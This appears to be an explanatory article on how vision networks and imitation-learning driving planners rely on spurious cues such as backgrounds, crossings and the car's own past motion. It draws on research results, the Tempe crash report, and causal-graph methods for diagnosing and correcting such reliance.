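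A trial can test the decision directly by giving the tool to some doctors and not to others, as Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients. Showing doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients overall. This is good evidence for that model, but not for the network. An overall result could also hide extra deaths in a small group, so a trial of a pneumonia tool would need to report results for patients with asthma separately and include enough of them to detect harm.

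## Background cues in the images that driving systems learn from

In photographs of roads, objects appear in predictable places. Pedestrians are mostly on pavements and crossings, cars are on asphalt, and signs warning of wildlife stand beside country roads. A network that learns from such photographs can use the background to recognise the object. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) notes that in Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, background such as road and pavement covers far more pixels than the objects do.

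*Noise or Signal* (2020) measured how much the backgrounds of everyday photographs reveal about the objects in them. Networks trained on backgrounds alone identified the object type, out of nine, about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Like the results from blanked-out lungs and moles, this shows only that the backgrounds contain usable information. But models also misclassified visible objects because of the background, especially when the background came from photographs of a different type of object.

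### A crossing as a clue and as a condition

Driving systems have good reasons to use context. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) gives crossing zones to a model that predicts where pedestrians will walk, because people's movements depend on their surroundings. Too little context also causes errors. *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a pedestrian standing at a corner who seemed to drift relative to the kerb as the car approached. The model had no information about the kerb's geometry and didn't correct for the car's own motion, so it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would cross.

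Context becomes dangerous when a system needs a crossing to recognise a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five of the dim upright shapes a camera picks up on crossings is a pedestrian, but only one in 100 of those in the middle of the road. One shape produces pixels that are 20 times as likely if it is a pedestrian as if it is something else. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives an 83% probability that the shape is a pedestrian if it is on a crossing, and 17% if it is in the middle of the road. A system that counts anything above 50% as a pedestrian will recognise the person on the crossing but miss the same person in the middle of the road.

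Both probabilities are right on average, so better calibration wouldn't help, but a clearer view would. If the evidence from the pixels were 2,000 to one in favour of a pedestrian, the probabilities would be 99.8% at a crossing and 95% elsewhere, so the crossing would make little difference. Developers can also lower the threshold, since a 17% chance of a person in the road is reason enough to brake. This suggests that harmful reliance on context should show up mainly with dim, distant or half-hidden objects, and that a test on clear daytime images could miss it.

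### Streets with the cars removed

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) measured how much a segmentation network relies on context. Such a network assigns every pixel to a category, such as road or pavement. They erased one object at a time from photographs in ADE20k, a general collection of scenes, and a second network filled the hole with plausible background. If the segmentation network recognises a road by its surface, it should label the rest of the road as before.

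Erasing cars substantially changed the segmentation of the road in 21% of images and of the pavement in 22%. In one example, the network predicted a pavement where there was none. The measure counts any large change, for better or worse, so these percentages are not error rates.

Shetty and colleagues argued that the network was not reacting to traces of the editing, because those should have caused errors everywhere, whereas only particular pairs of objects affected each other. Some of those pairs were harmless, such as a plant and its pot. Erasing the plant often changed the pot's label to a rubbish bin, which an empty pot resembles.

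They also compared unedited photographs, 258 with cars and 149 without. The table shows how well the predicted area matched the true one, measured as their overlap divided by the total area they cover (1 is perfect). The second network had also trained on images with objects erased.

| Network | Road, with cars | Road, no cars | Pavement, with cars | Pavement, no cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
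| Trained with objects erased | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The drop in the first row could mean that streets without cars are harder to segment. The comparison between the rows is better evidence of reliance on cars, because both networks were given the same photographs and the second improved only where there were no cars. But the improvement closed less than a third of each gap. The rest could come from harder images or from reliance that the training didn't remove. Erasing cars from images still affected the second network's segmentation of roads in 9% of cases and of pavements in 14%.

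ADE20k is not a driving dataset, but *What Do They See?* (2026) applies the same idea to real driving images. The researchers erased each object in turn and measured how a driving model's output changed. They filled the holes with a photorealistic image generator instead of blacking them out, so that the model would respond to the missing object and not to an unfamiliar black patch. A changed output still needs interpretation, because erasing a pedestrian from the car's path should change what the car does.

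### Traffic signs in the wrong surroundings

Traffic signs allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can render the same signs in any setting. For *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) made six synthetic datasets of 82 German signs. In three, each sign appeared in its most likely environment under the German traffic code, so a wildlife warning had a natural background and a warning about children had an urban one. In the other three, the backgrounds were random. Within each group of three, the datasets differed in how much the camera angle varied. Each dataset had 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images.

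They trained three kinds of network and tested each at two points in training, which gave 18 comparisons. In 16 of them, accuracy was lowest when networks were trained on matched backgrounds and tested on random ones, as expected if the networks had learned to use the background. But the effect was tiny. On random backgrounds, networks trained on matched backgrounds scored at most 0.08 percentage points lower than those trained on random ones, a difference of about 39 images in 49,200. On matched backgrounds, the networks trained on matched backgrounds did slightly but consistently better than those trained on random ones.

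This doesn't show that backgrounds are harmless on real roads. Nearly all the accuracies were above 99%, so the background could add little to the information in the signs themselves. The background was also a weak clue, because knowing whether a scene is urban or natural rules out at most about half of the 82 signs. In the worst COVID-19 datasets, by contrast, the source of an image was enough to identify its label. Sielemann and colleagues suggested adding rain, snow, fog and more obstructions to make the test harder.

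In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) explain that the software lights each sign from the photographed surroundings, so changing the background also changes the light on the sign. In the background experiment, 13 of the 70 urban settings were at night, compared with four of the 70 natural ones. A network could therefore learn something about the environment from the sign's own pixels.

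The researchers also used saliency methods to estimate how much of each decision came from the sign. By one method, networks trained on matched backgrounds usually gave the background slightly more weight. But networks that recognised signs of only one shape gave the background less weight than networks that handled every shape, presumably because detecting a sign's outline requires information from the area around it. Attention to the background therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has learned a shortcut.

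### New backgrounds for vehicles and people

Detecting an object is harder than naming a sign that fills the image, because the system also has to find the object. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, cut the vehicles and people out of Cityscapes images and pasted them onto random backgrounds. They scored detectors from 0 to 100, counting a detection as correct if its box sufficiently overlapped the true one. A standard detector's score fell from 65.4 to 43.1, and the score of a stronger detector, designed to cope with new conditions, fell from 70.1 to 50.7.

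Pasting objects onto random backgrounds leaves unnatural edges and mismatched light, which could account for some of the drop in score. A fairer comparison would also paste the same objects onto other streets. Son and colleagues also proposed a remedy that separates object pixels from background pixels inside the network, and it scored 59.8 on the random backgrounds. But their method uses the objects' true outlines even during testing, and a car on the road doesn't have those. Enlarging the outlines by about 10% lowered the method's score on ordinary images from 73.6 to 65.6, roughly the same as the standard detector's.

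Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) dealt with the pasting problem more thoroughly in *ContextShift*, though with everyday photographs instead of road scenes. They put new natural backgrounds into 1,079 photographs of single objects, including vehicles, and tested five modern detectors. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false alarms fell. A standard summary score kept 78% to 93% of its value, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen a moderate decline and not the large rise in missed objects.

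Most of the missed objects were far from being detected. The detectors often proposed no box in the right place, so lowering the confidence threshold recovered only part of the loss. In a driving system, this would be worse than a low-confidence detection, because later stages can't take account of an object that the detector never reported.

Changing the method of blending didn't remove the effect. More convincingly, Zlotnikov and colleagues found a smaller version of it in unedited photographs. They ranked 36,335 objects by how often that type of object occurs in that type of scene and divided them into five equal groups. Compared with the middle group, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical group and 8% to 23% more in the most typical, so a familiar setting doesn't always help. Pasting can't explain this result, though the groups can also differ in other ways, such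 as the size of the objects.

Training on altered images can reduce the problem. When the researchers added about 11,000 of them to one detector's training set, it missed 9% to 21% fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the type of alteration. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested a harder case using synthetic images that linked four types of vehicle, such as pickup trucks, to four settings, such as off-road tracks. Most standard methods for resisting spurious correlations failed almost completely. Swapping backgrounds during training worked much better, especially when the researchers supplied the exact outlines of the vehicles.

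### Obstacles on railway tracks

Railway images contain too few obstacles for a network to learn from. Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, therefore trained a network on tracks without obstacles and treated anything on the rails that didn't look like track as a possible obstacle. They limited the network to a small patch around each pixel. A network that uses the whole scene can become overconfident that everything between the rails is track, because it always was in training.

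This design limits the use of context without requiring anyone to list the misleading cues. It outperformed the other learned methods that Brucker and colleagues tested, but they had to paste obstacles into the test images because no public dataset of real ones existed. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) has since provided 12,205 railway images with 33,556 labelled outlines of people. All the images come from one test centre in Görlitz, Germany, so researchers can't use them to test whether a detector works against other backgrounds.

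### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an explanation other than a learned background cue, although the accident looks like one that such a cue would cause.

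The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. It also predicted movement by assigning goals to objects, such as following the lane for a vehicle, but it wasn't designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing there or elsewhere between junctions.

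The assumption about where people cross was therefore part of the system's design, where an engineer could find and change it without running an experiment. However, in describing the recorded data, the NTSB wrote that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, which could mean that the location also affected recognition. In its later analysis, the NTSB explained that the system could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would cross there.

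Neither passage mentions a cue learned from training images, and the official causes don't include one. The NTSB's probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone. It also cited Uber's poor safety practices, the pedestrian's own actions and weak state oversight. One investigation can't establish whether learned cues have played a part in other crashes. To detect such a cue, investigators would have to not only replay the sensor data but also alter the scene, for example by adding a crossing, and check whether the classification changed.

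### Why proof is harder on the road

There is good experimental evidence that vision networks respond to backgrounds, but very little on how often this makes a car on the road miss a person. The experiments mostly used research models with public or synthetic images. Companies keep their driving systems and fleet recordings largely private, so outsiders can't easily test a system in use the way Winkler and colleagues tested the effect of ink on an approved skin-cancer network.

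Even with full access, researchers would have to decide which responses count as faults. A pedestrian crossing should affect a prediction of where someone will walk, whereas ink beside a mole should not affect a diagnosis. In the Tempe car, recognition and path prediction were separate steps that investigators could examine individually. If a single network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, a crossing that changes the output could have affected either recognition or path prediction.

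A test in another city may not reveal that a detector relies on crossings to recognize pedestrians, because people there use crossings too. The test would need to include enough pedestrians away from crossings, with labels recording where each one stood, so that developers could measure the detector's performance on them separately.

A physical experiment could avoid both the missing labels and the artefacts of image editing. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle in front of the same model of Volvo. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact. Researchers could isolate the effect of a painted crossing by repeating such a test with and without one, at the same speed and in the same light, much like photographing a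 mole with and without ink.

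## Driving systems that copy the driver's past motion

Many driving systems receive the car's own recent motion as an input, as well as data about the scene. Engineers train these systems by imitation learning, which means they record sensor data and the driver's actions, then train a network to predict each action from the data. Ordinary cars can supply the recordings, and engineers don't have to write a rule for every junction. But drivers mostly continue what they were already doing, so a network can predict the next action from the last one with little information about the road.

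Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the system records ten frames a second. The rule "a stopped car stays stopped" is right for 299 of the 300 frames and wrong only when the driver sets off. A network that reads the traffic light correctly in 98% of frames would score worse, although it would be far more likely to set off when the light turns green.

### More information, worse driving

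A network can infer the driver's last action from a speed reading, a list of past positions or several successive images. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the dashboard is visible in the training images, the network learns to brake when the light is on. This works on recordings, but when the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it can't serve as a cue to start braking. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to learn to brake for what's on the road, such as a pedestrian.

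The example is a thought experiment that illustrates causal confusion, in which a network treats something that only accompanies the driver's action as the cause of that action. The previous moment is the confounder because it influences both what the sensors record now and what the driver does next.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simple control tasks, including the video game Pong. In the games, they drew a small number on the screen to show the previous action. In Pong, the network given this number predicted held-out expert actions better than a network without it, but earned less reward when it played.

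For driving, they cited an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks had the same design, but only one received the car's past path:

| Input | Prediction error on recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely between drives. Still, the network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse on all three measures, and two other driving studies had reported that adding history hurt performance.

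To address this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in simulated tasks and favoured those that earned the most reward. In two of the tasks, this took only tens of trial runs. They didn't test it in realistic driving, where trying a bad subset would mean letting a faulty system drive. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids such trials by assuming from the start that the misleading cue is the previous action. This simplifies training, but the method can't correct for misleading cues that haven't been identified in advance.

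Researchers also disagree about the diagnosis. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier paper attributed the problem to feedback rather than causal confusion. In this account, a network's errors lead it into situations missing from the recordings, where it makes more errors. Asking an expert what to do in those situations is a general remedy under either diagnosis, but it takes a lot of work. The less laborious fixes each address one form of the problem, and nobody has shown that any of them works on another.

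### Cars that stop and never restart

Codevilla, López and colleagues found the waiting-car problem in a realistic simulator (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). Their networks learned from a program that drove with perfect knowledge of the simulated town. Each network received one camera image, a route command and the car's speed. The researchers couldn't leave out the speed, because a network needs it to judge whether to accelerate or brake.

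Some of the cars stopped, for example at a red light, and never moved again, which Codevilla and colleagues called the inertia problem. It became more common overall as they added training data. The table compares networks trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving, tested in towns without other traffic. The drives that ran out of time include those in which the car got stuck.

| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Out of time, 10 hours | Out of time, 100 hours |
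|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town, new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

The researchers attribute the harm to the extra hours mostly repeating common behaviour and adding little variety. More data did help slightly in the new town with familiar weather. Chance in training also matters. Two networks that differed only in their random starting point failed in different ways, one by hitting more vehicles and the other by stopping too often.

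Overcaution alone does not explain why the cars got stuck, because the 100-hour network also ran red lights. In the new town with new weather, it drove through 78% of the traffic lights on red, compared with 27% in the training conditions.

To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of how fast the car should be going. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The network achieved these rates while driving in a simulator, though some cars still got stuck.

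### Planning with the cameras blanked out

Four years later, two teams found that a planner could do well on a standard test without sensing the road. The test uses nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and measures how far a planned path is from the one the human driver took over the next three seconds. For *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received the car's past path and motion but no camera or laser data. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners that processed the scene.

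Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past path came from the human driver and might give away the answer. They removed it, leaving only speed, acceleration, heading and a route command. They then compared this network, Ego-MLP, with two well-known camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, and added a measure of how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road:

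| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, own motion and route command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD trained without own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

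Ego-MLP matched the camera-based planners on the two usual measures, error and collisions. It did worse at staying on the road, which is difficult without camera input. The road-edge measure is also flawed, because a planner that barely moves scores very well on it.

The blank-image test is good evidence that VAD relied heavily on the car's own motion. VAD could no longer detect any objects, yet its average error rose by only 9 cm. Li and colleagues described its planning as largely unaffected, but that understates the effect, since collisions rose by more than half.

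They also falsified the speed reading, and halving it raised VAD's error to 3.19 m. This is weaker evidence of a fault, since any planner needs the vehicle's speed, but a safe system should detect when the speed reading conflicts with the camera images.

Ego-MLP could do so well partly because the car was driving straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. In most of those scenes, continuing at the current speed and turning rate is nearly the right answer.

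### Why a recording hides the shortcut

Scoring a planner against a recording is called open-loop testing, because the planner's decisions never affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, usually in a simulator, and must respond to the results of its decisions.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the human driver brakes for three seconds, or 30 frames. A network that copies past motion gets the first frame wrong, because the car wasn't braking yet. After that, the recorded speed is falling because the human has reacted to the pedestrian, so the network predicts more braking and is right for the other 29 frames. In a closed-loop test, where the network controls the car, it gets the same first frame wrong, so the car doesn't slow down. The network then keeps predicting no braking, and the car hits the pedestrian.

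*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore treats open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence, since they can't measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. Open-loop tests can also be too harsh. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they often penalise a valid alternative to what the human did. Newer open-loop scores that account for safety correlate better with closed-loop results, according to the same survey, but the two kinds of test still rank some planners differently.

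More varied recordings can help open-loop tests expose planners that rely on past motion. On the scenes in *DriveE2E* (2025), the motion-only network from Zhai and colleagues had the largest open-loop error of the planners tested, and its success rate when driving was 1%. Its nuScenes result therefore reflects both the open-loop method and the dataset's many easy, straight drives.

Closed-loop tests can also fail to reveal shortcuts. Bench2Drive, now the usual closed-loop benchmark for these planners, has 220 simulated routes, each built around one difficult situation. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) cites evidence that planners given a target point on the route learn to steer towards it instead of working out the steering from the road. The simulator also supplies this point during the test, so the shortcut keeps working.

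### Checking a planner against physics

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, test a finished planner by removing one detected object at a time and measuring how much the planned path changes. They then estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the object could physically matter to the car. Leaving out a term for differences between conditions such as weather, which their single-frame test on real data couldn't use, the score is:

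suspicion = influence on the plan × (1 − physical relevance)

Physical relevance depends on whether the object is in or moving into the car's path, how soon the two could collide, what kind of object it is and how confidently the system detected it. The method flags objects that score above 0.5, unless their relevance is 0.6 or more. A mailbox well off the road with an influence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.1 scores 0.81, so the method flags it. A car directly ahead with the same influence is exempt because its relevance is 0.8. The researchers use physics because statistics alone can't separate a cause from a cue that always appears with it in the data.

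In 400 artificial scenes, the researchers programmed a simple planner to brake for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. The method found 89% of the cases in which the planner relied on one of these objects, and 95% of its flags were correct. Flagging by influence alone found 92% of the cases, but only 34% of those flags were correct. The test suits the method because the planted shortcuts were objects away from the car's path, which is the kind the method is designed to detect.

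Guo and colleagues then examined SparseDrive, a public planner, on 81 nuScenes frames. Removing a relevant object changed the plan by 0.046 on average, about 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one. However, removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed it by 0.048 on average. They concluded that SparseDrive sometimes relies as heavily on an irrelevant object as on a relevant one. But this exaggerates the problem, because it compares the most influential of roughly 40 irrelevant objects per frame with the average relevant one. It would be fairer to use the most influential relevant object in each frame.

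The definition of "spurious" is also too broad for safe driving. A child standing still on the pavement, outside the car's path, has a physical relevance of zero under the formula, so the method could flag a planner for sensibly slowing down. The method also removes only objects, not the car's own speed, so it can't detect the shortcut that Li and colleagues found.

Hiding the flagged objects from SparseDrive slightly increased its average error, from 0.89 to 0.96 m, and its collision rate, from 0% to 0.08%. A measure of the plan's stability improved from 0.887 to 0.896, but the researchers acknowledge that this measure overstates the benefit on real data. They argue, fairly, that error against a recording can't show what the planner relies on. But they left closed-loop testing to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the method improves driving.

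### Retraining the planner

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrain VAD to rely less on the typical context of a scene. For example, if other cars in the training data brake mostly at junctions, a planner may learn to slow down at every junction and react too late to a car braking elsewhere.

They first ran a trained VAD over all the training data and grouped its internal representations into a small set of typical contexts. Then they added modules that estimate the part of each representation that the context alone would predict, and subtract some of it. Finally, they retrained the whole network from scratch. The contexts stand in for the confounders, so the method can't correct for a confounder that the contexts don't capture.

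CausalVAD reduced the average nuScenes error from 0.74 to 0.54 m and collisions from 0.44% to 0.11% compared with VAD-tiny, a smaller version of VAD. When Tang and colleagues set the speed reading to zero, the error rose to 4.80 m for CausalVAD and 6.94 m for VAD-tiny. They took this as a sign that CausalVAD relies less on the car's own motion, but both errors grew about ninefold, so the relative dependence hardly changed. The difference was much larger at an absurd reading of 100 metres per second, where the error grew 11-fold for CausalVAD and 25-fold for VAD-tiny.

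*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that human paths contain random variation, such as personal style and small steering errors, which makes it harder for a network to learn why the driver acted. It replaces points on the human path with nearby points on the centre of the lane as the planner's training targets, and penalises plans that overlap with the predicted paths of other road users.

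Both teams tested their planners in closed loop on Bench2Drive:

| Planner | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-tiny | 42.73 | 14.18% |
| VAD | 44.35 | 16.91% |
| CausalVAD | 49.83 | 19.42% |
| DriveMoE, designed for closed-loop driving | 74.22 | 48.64% |
| Lane-centre training (Huang and colleagues) | 78.08 | 48.64% |

CausalVAD improved closed-loop driving, succeeding on about 43 of the 220 routes compared with 31 for VAD-tiny, but it still failed on about four routes out of five. Its lead over the full VAD is only about six routes. Chance in training had a large effect on the networks that Codevilla and colleagues studied, so repeated training runs would be needed to confirm that lead.

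The planner from Huang and colleagues did much better, and it clearly outperformed a version with the same design that only imitated the human path. The planner receives a goal point, so the target-point shortcut may have raised its score. But the imitation version had the same input, so the shortcut can't easily explain the difference between them. The result supports the training method more than the claim that noise in human paths causes causal confusion, because staying in the centre of the lane and away from other cars is good driving in the simulator whether or not that claim is true.

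### Planners that explain themselves

Some newer planners use a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, to reason in words before choosing an action. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested whether this reasoning reflects what is in the scene. They trained five small open models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. Each model had two versions, one of which first had to explain what would have prevented the accident.

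The explanations made most of the models more cautious but no better at identifying when caution was needed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop in 45.7% of the cases where stopping was right, up from 21.7% without the explanations. But it kept its speed in only 45.1% of the cases where it should have, down from 59.3%. In ordinary videos without an accident, it wrongly chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, up from 25%.

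Oh and Lee then hid parts of the videos. If a model reasons from the scene, hiding the object that causes the accident should change its decision more often than hiding something irrelevant. People showed this pattern, but most of the models did not. With explanations, Qwen changed its decision in 52.4% of cases when the hidden part was the cause, 54.6% when it was an irrelevant object and 51.9% when it was a patch of background. Such high rates for background suggest that the models also react to the editing, or that their answers are unstable. Either would make a real response to the cause harder to detect.

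Added text did affect the same model's decisions, but not in a way that fit the text's meaning. When the researchers added text about hazards to the accident-free videos, unnecessary braking rose from 69% to 72%, but neutral text about safe conditions raised it to 79%. The models tested had one to seven billion parameters, and larger commercial ones may behave differently.

A separate experiment on ordinary drives suggests why such explanations can appear to improve planning. In 1,676 examples, the human driver steered the car at least half a metre sideways. A model trained with explanations planned such a movement in 5.6% of these examples, compared with 18.9% for a model trained without them. Most nuScenes drives go straight, so a planner that rarely turns can still have a low average error. Oh and Lee did not run a closed-loop test, in which a car that failed to turn would leave its route.

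## What the cases share, drawn as causal graphs

A hospital marker and a chest drain are both visible objects that predict the label, but they came to predict it in different ways, so balancing cases across hospitals helps only with the marker. Researchers record such differences in a causal graph, where arrows show which variables directly influence which others. They use the graph to work out which remedies can work.

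### Arrows and paths

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sets out the rules for drawing causal graphs. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with nothing else changed, would change the probabilities for B. Pneumonia makes the lungs look hazy, so an arrow runs from pneumonia to haziness. Swapping the metal marker on an X-ray wouldn't give anyone pneumonia, so no arrow runs from the marker to pneumonia. Leaving out an arrow is also a strong assumption, because it rules out any direct effect.

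Two variables can be associated if a path of arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Whether the path carries an association depends on the variables in the middle, and there are three basic patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Are the ends associated? | And with the middle fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | asthma → intensive care → survival | Yes | No |
| Common cause | marker ← hospital → pneumonia | Yes | No |
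| Common effect | pneumonia → X-ray taken ← heart disease | No | Yes |

Fixing the middle variable means comparing only cases that share its value, such as patients from one hospital. One blocked variable is enough to stop the association along a longer path. A common effect blocks its path by default, but fixing it or one of its consequences opens the path.

A chain and a common cause have identical entries in the last two columns, so the frequencies of the three variables can't show which pattern produced them.

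### A correlation made by selection

The common effect is the least intuitive pattern, so here is an example with invented numbers. Of 10,000 patients at a clinic, 10% have pneumonia and 10% have an enlarged heart, and neither condition affects the other. Pneumonia is then equally common among patients with an enlarged heart (100 of 1,000) and patients with a normal heart (900 of 9,000).

The clinic X-rays everyone who has either condition, but only one in ten of the 8,100 patients who have neither. Its archive therefore holds 1,710 patients with a normal heart, and 900 of them (53%) have pneumonia. Among the patients with an enlarged heart, the share is still 10%. A network trained on this archive would learn that an enlarged heart is strong evidence against pneumonia, and a random test split would show the same pattern. The correlation is due entirely to selection bias, because the archive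 omits the other 7,290 patients who have neither condition.

Castro and colleagues classify data selection by what it depends on. If selection depends only on the image, the relation between image and label stays the same, although some kinds of image become rarer. If it depends only on the label, the disease becomes more or less common in the data. If it depends on both, or on causes of both, new associations can appear. They also warn that a dataset of biopsied skin lesions doesn't represent pigmented lesions in general, because doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious.

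The COVID-19 datasets of 2020 fit this pattern, because both infection and source determined which images researchers included. This selection would have linked source to label even if infection rates had been the same at every hospital.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Main path | What the graph permits |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital marker | marker ← hospital → pneumonia | Balance or adjust for the hospital |
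| COVID-19 datasets | source → inclusion ← infection | Collect both classes from every source |
| Chest drain | collapsed lung → treatment → drain | Break the link with drain labels, or collect untreated patients |
| Ink beside a mole | melanoma → suspicious look → doctor's suspicion → ink | Remove the cue by photographing the mole before marking it |
| Asthma | asthma → intensive care → survival | Change the label, or collect data on the decision itself |
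| Pedestrian crossing | crossing → pedestrian present | Collect pedestrians in other places |
| Past braking | past braking ← hazard → next braking | Withhold past motion, or let the system drive |

Only some of these cues are linked to the disease by a confounder. The drain and the ink are consequences of the disease, so comparing patients within one hospital doesn't remove the correlation.

Ink and drains have to be handled differently. A photograph taken before the doctor marks the skin shows the same mole, so removing the ink loses only information about the doctor's opinion. Painting a drain out of an X-ray leaves a lung that the drain has already been treating, so a network trained on such images would still have few untreated cases to learn from.

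For asthma, a changed label could count any need for intensive care as a bad outcome, roughly as the Pittsburgh team's 2005 models did. Patients with asthma would then no longer appear to be at low risk. But the new label would still depend on care, though in a different way, because it partly records doctors' admission habits.

In driving, past braking is a stand-in for a hazard, such as a pedestrian who has already been in the road for a second. If the network could detect the hazard perfectly from the camera image, past braking would add little. But the image is hard to interpret, and the speed reading, which reflects past braking, is exact, so past braking is easier to use.

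### The adjustment formula

When a recorded common cause produces the association, a simple calculation removes it. Let Y be the disease, X the marker and H the hospital. The formula is:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₕ P(Y | X = x, H = h) × P(H = h)

The "do" means that someone sets X to x instead of observing it. The right-hand side averages each hospital's disease rate among patients with that marker value, weighting each rate by the hospital's share of all patients.

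Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 patients each. Hospital A has more pneumonia and uses more markers, but within each hospital the markers have nothing to do with the disease:

| | With marker | Of whom ill | Without marker | Of whom ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 900 | 270 (30%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Hospital B | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Both together | 1,000 | 280 (28%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |

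In the pooled data, a patient with a marker is more than twice as likely to be ill as one without. Adjusting for the hospital gives an illness rate of ½ × 30% + ½ × 10% = 20% both with and without a marker, so a model should give the marker no weight. Guo and colleagues use the same formula for driving planners, replacing the hospital with the scene's context, such as weather and road layout.

The formula requires data on every combination it averages over. In the COVID-19 datasets, everyone from the same source has the same label, so the disease rate within each source is 0% or 100% regardless of the marker. The adjusted effect of the marker is zero, as it should be, but the adjusted effect of hazy lungs is also zero. For asthma, the calculation requires the death rate of patients treated at home, but the hospital records contain no such patients.

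Adjusting for every recorded variable can also create false links. At the clinic above, pneumonia and enlarged hearts were unrelated until the data were restricted to patients who had an X-ray, which created a false link between them. Adjusting for whether a patient had an X-ray would create the same link.

More data from the same source doesn't replace adjusting for a confounder. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a confounder that influences both a misleading feature and the target, then reverses the feature's sign in the test data. The ordinary model's squared error was about 18 times its training error, however many examples it had, while the adjusted model's error hardly changed. The factor of 18 depends on the simulation's settings, but the lack of improvement with more data applies more generally.

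### Balancing and its hidden requirements

Balancing applies a similar idea to the training data. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) weight each example by P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z), where Y is the label and Z is the variable that should stop predicting it. If Z is the hospital, each ill patient at hospital A gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.15 = 0.67, and each ill patient at hospital B gets 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 2. After weighting, both hospitals have 200 ill patients and 800 healthy ones.

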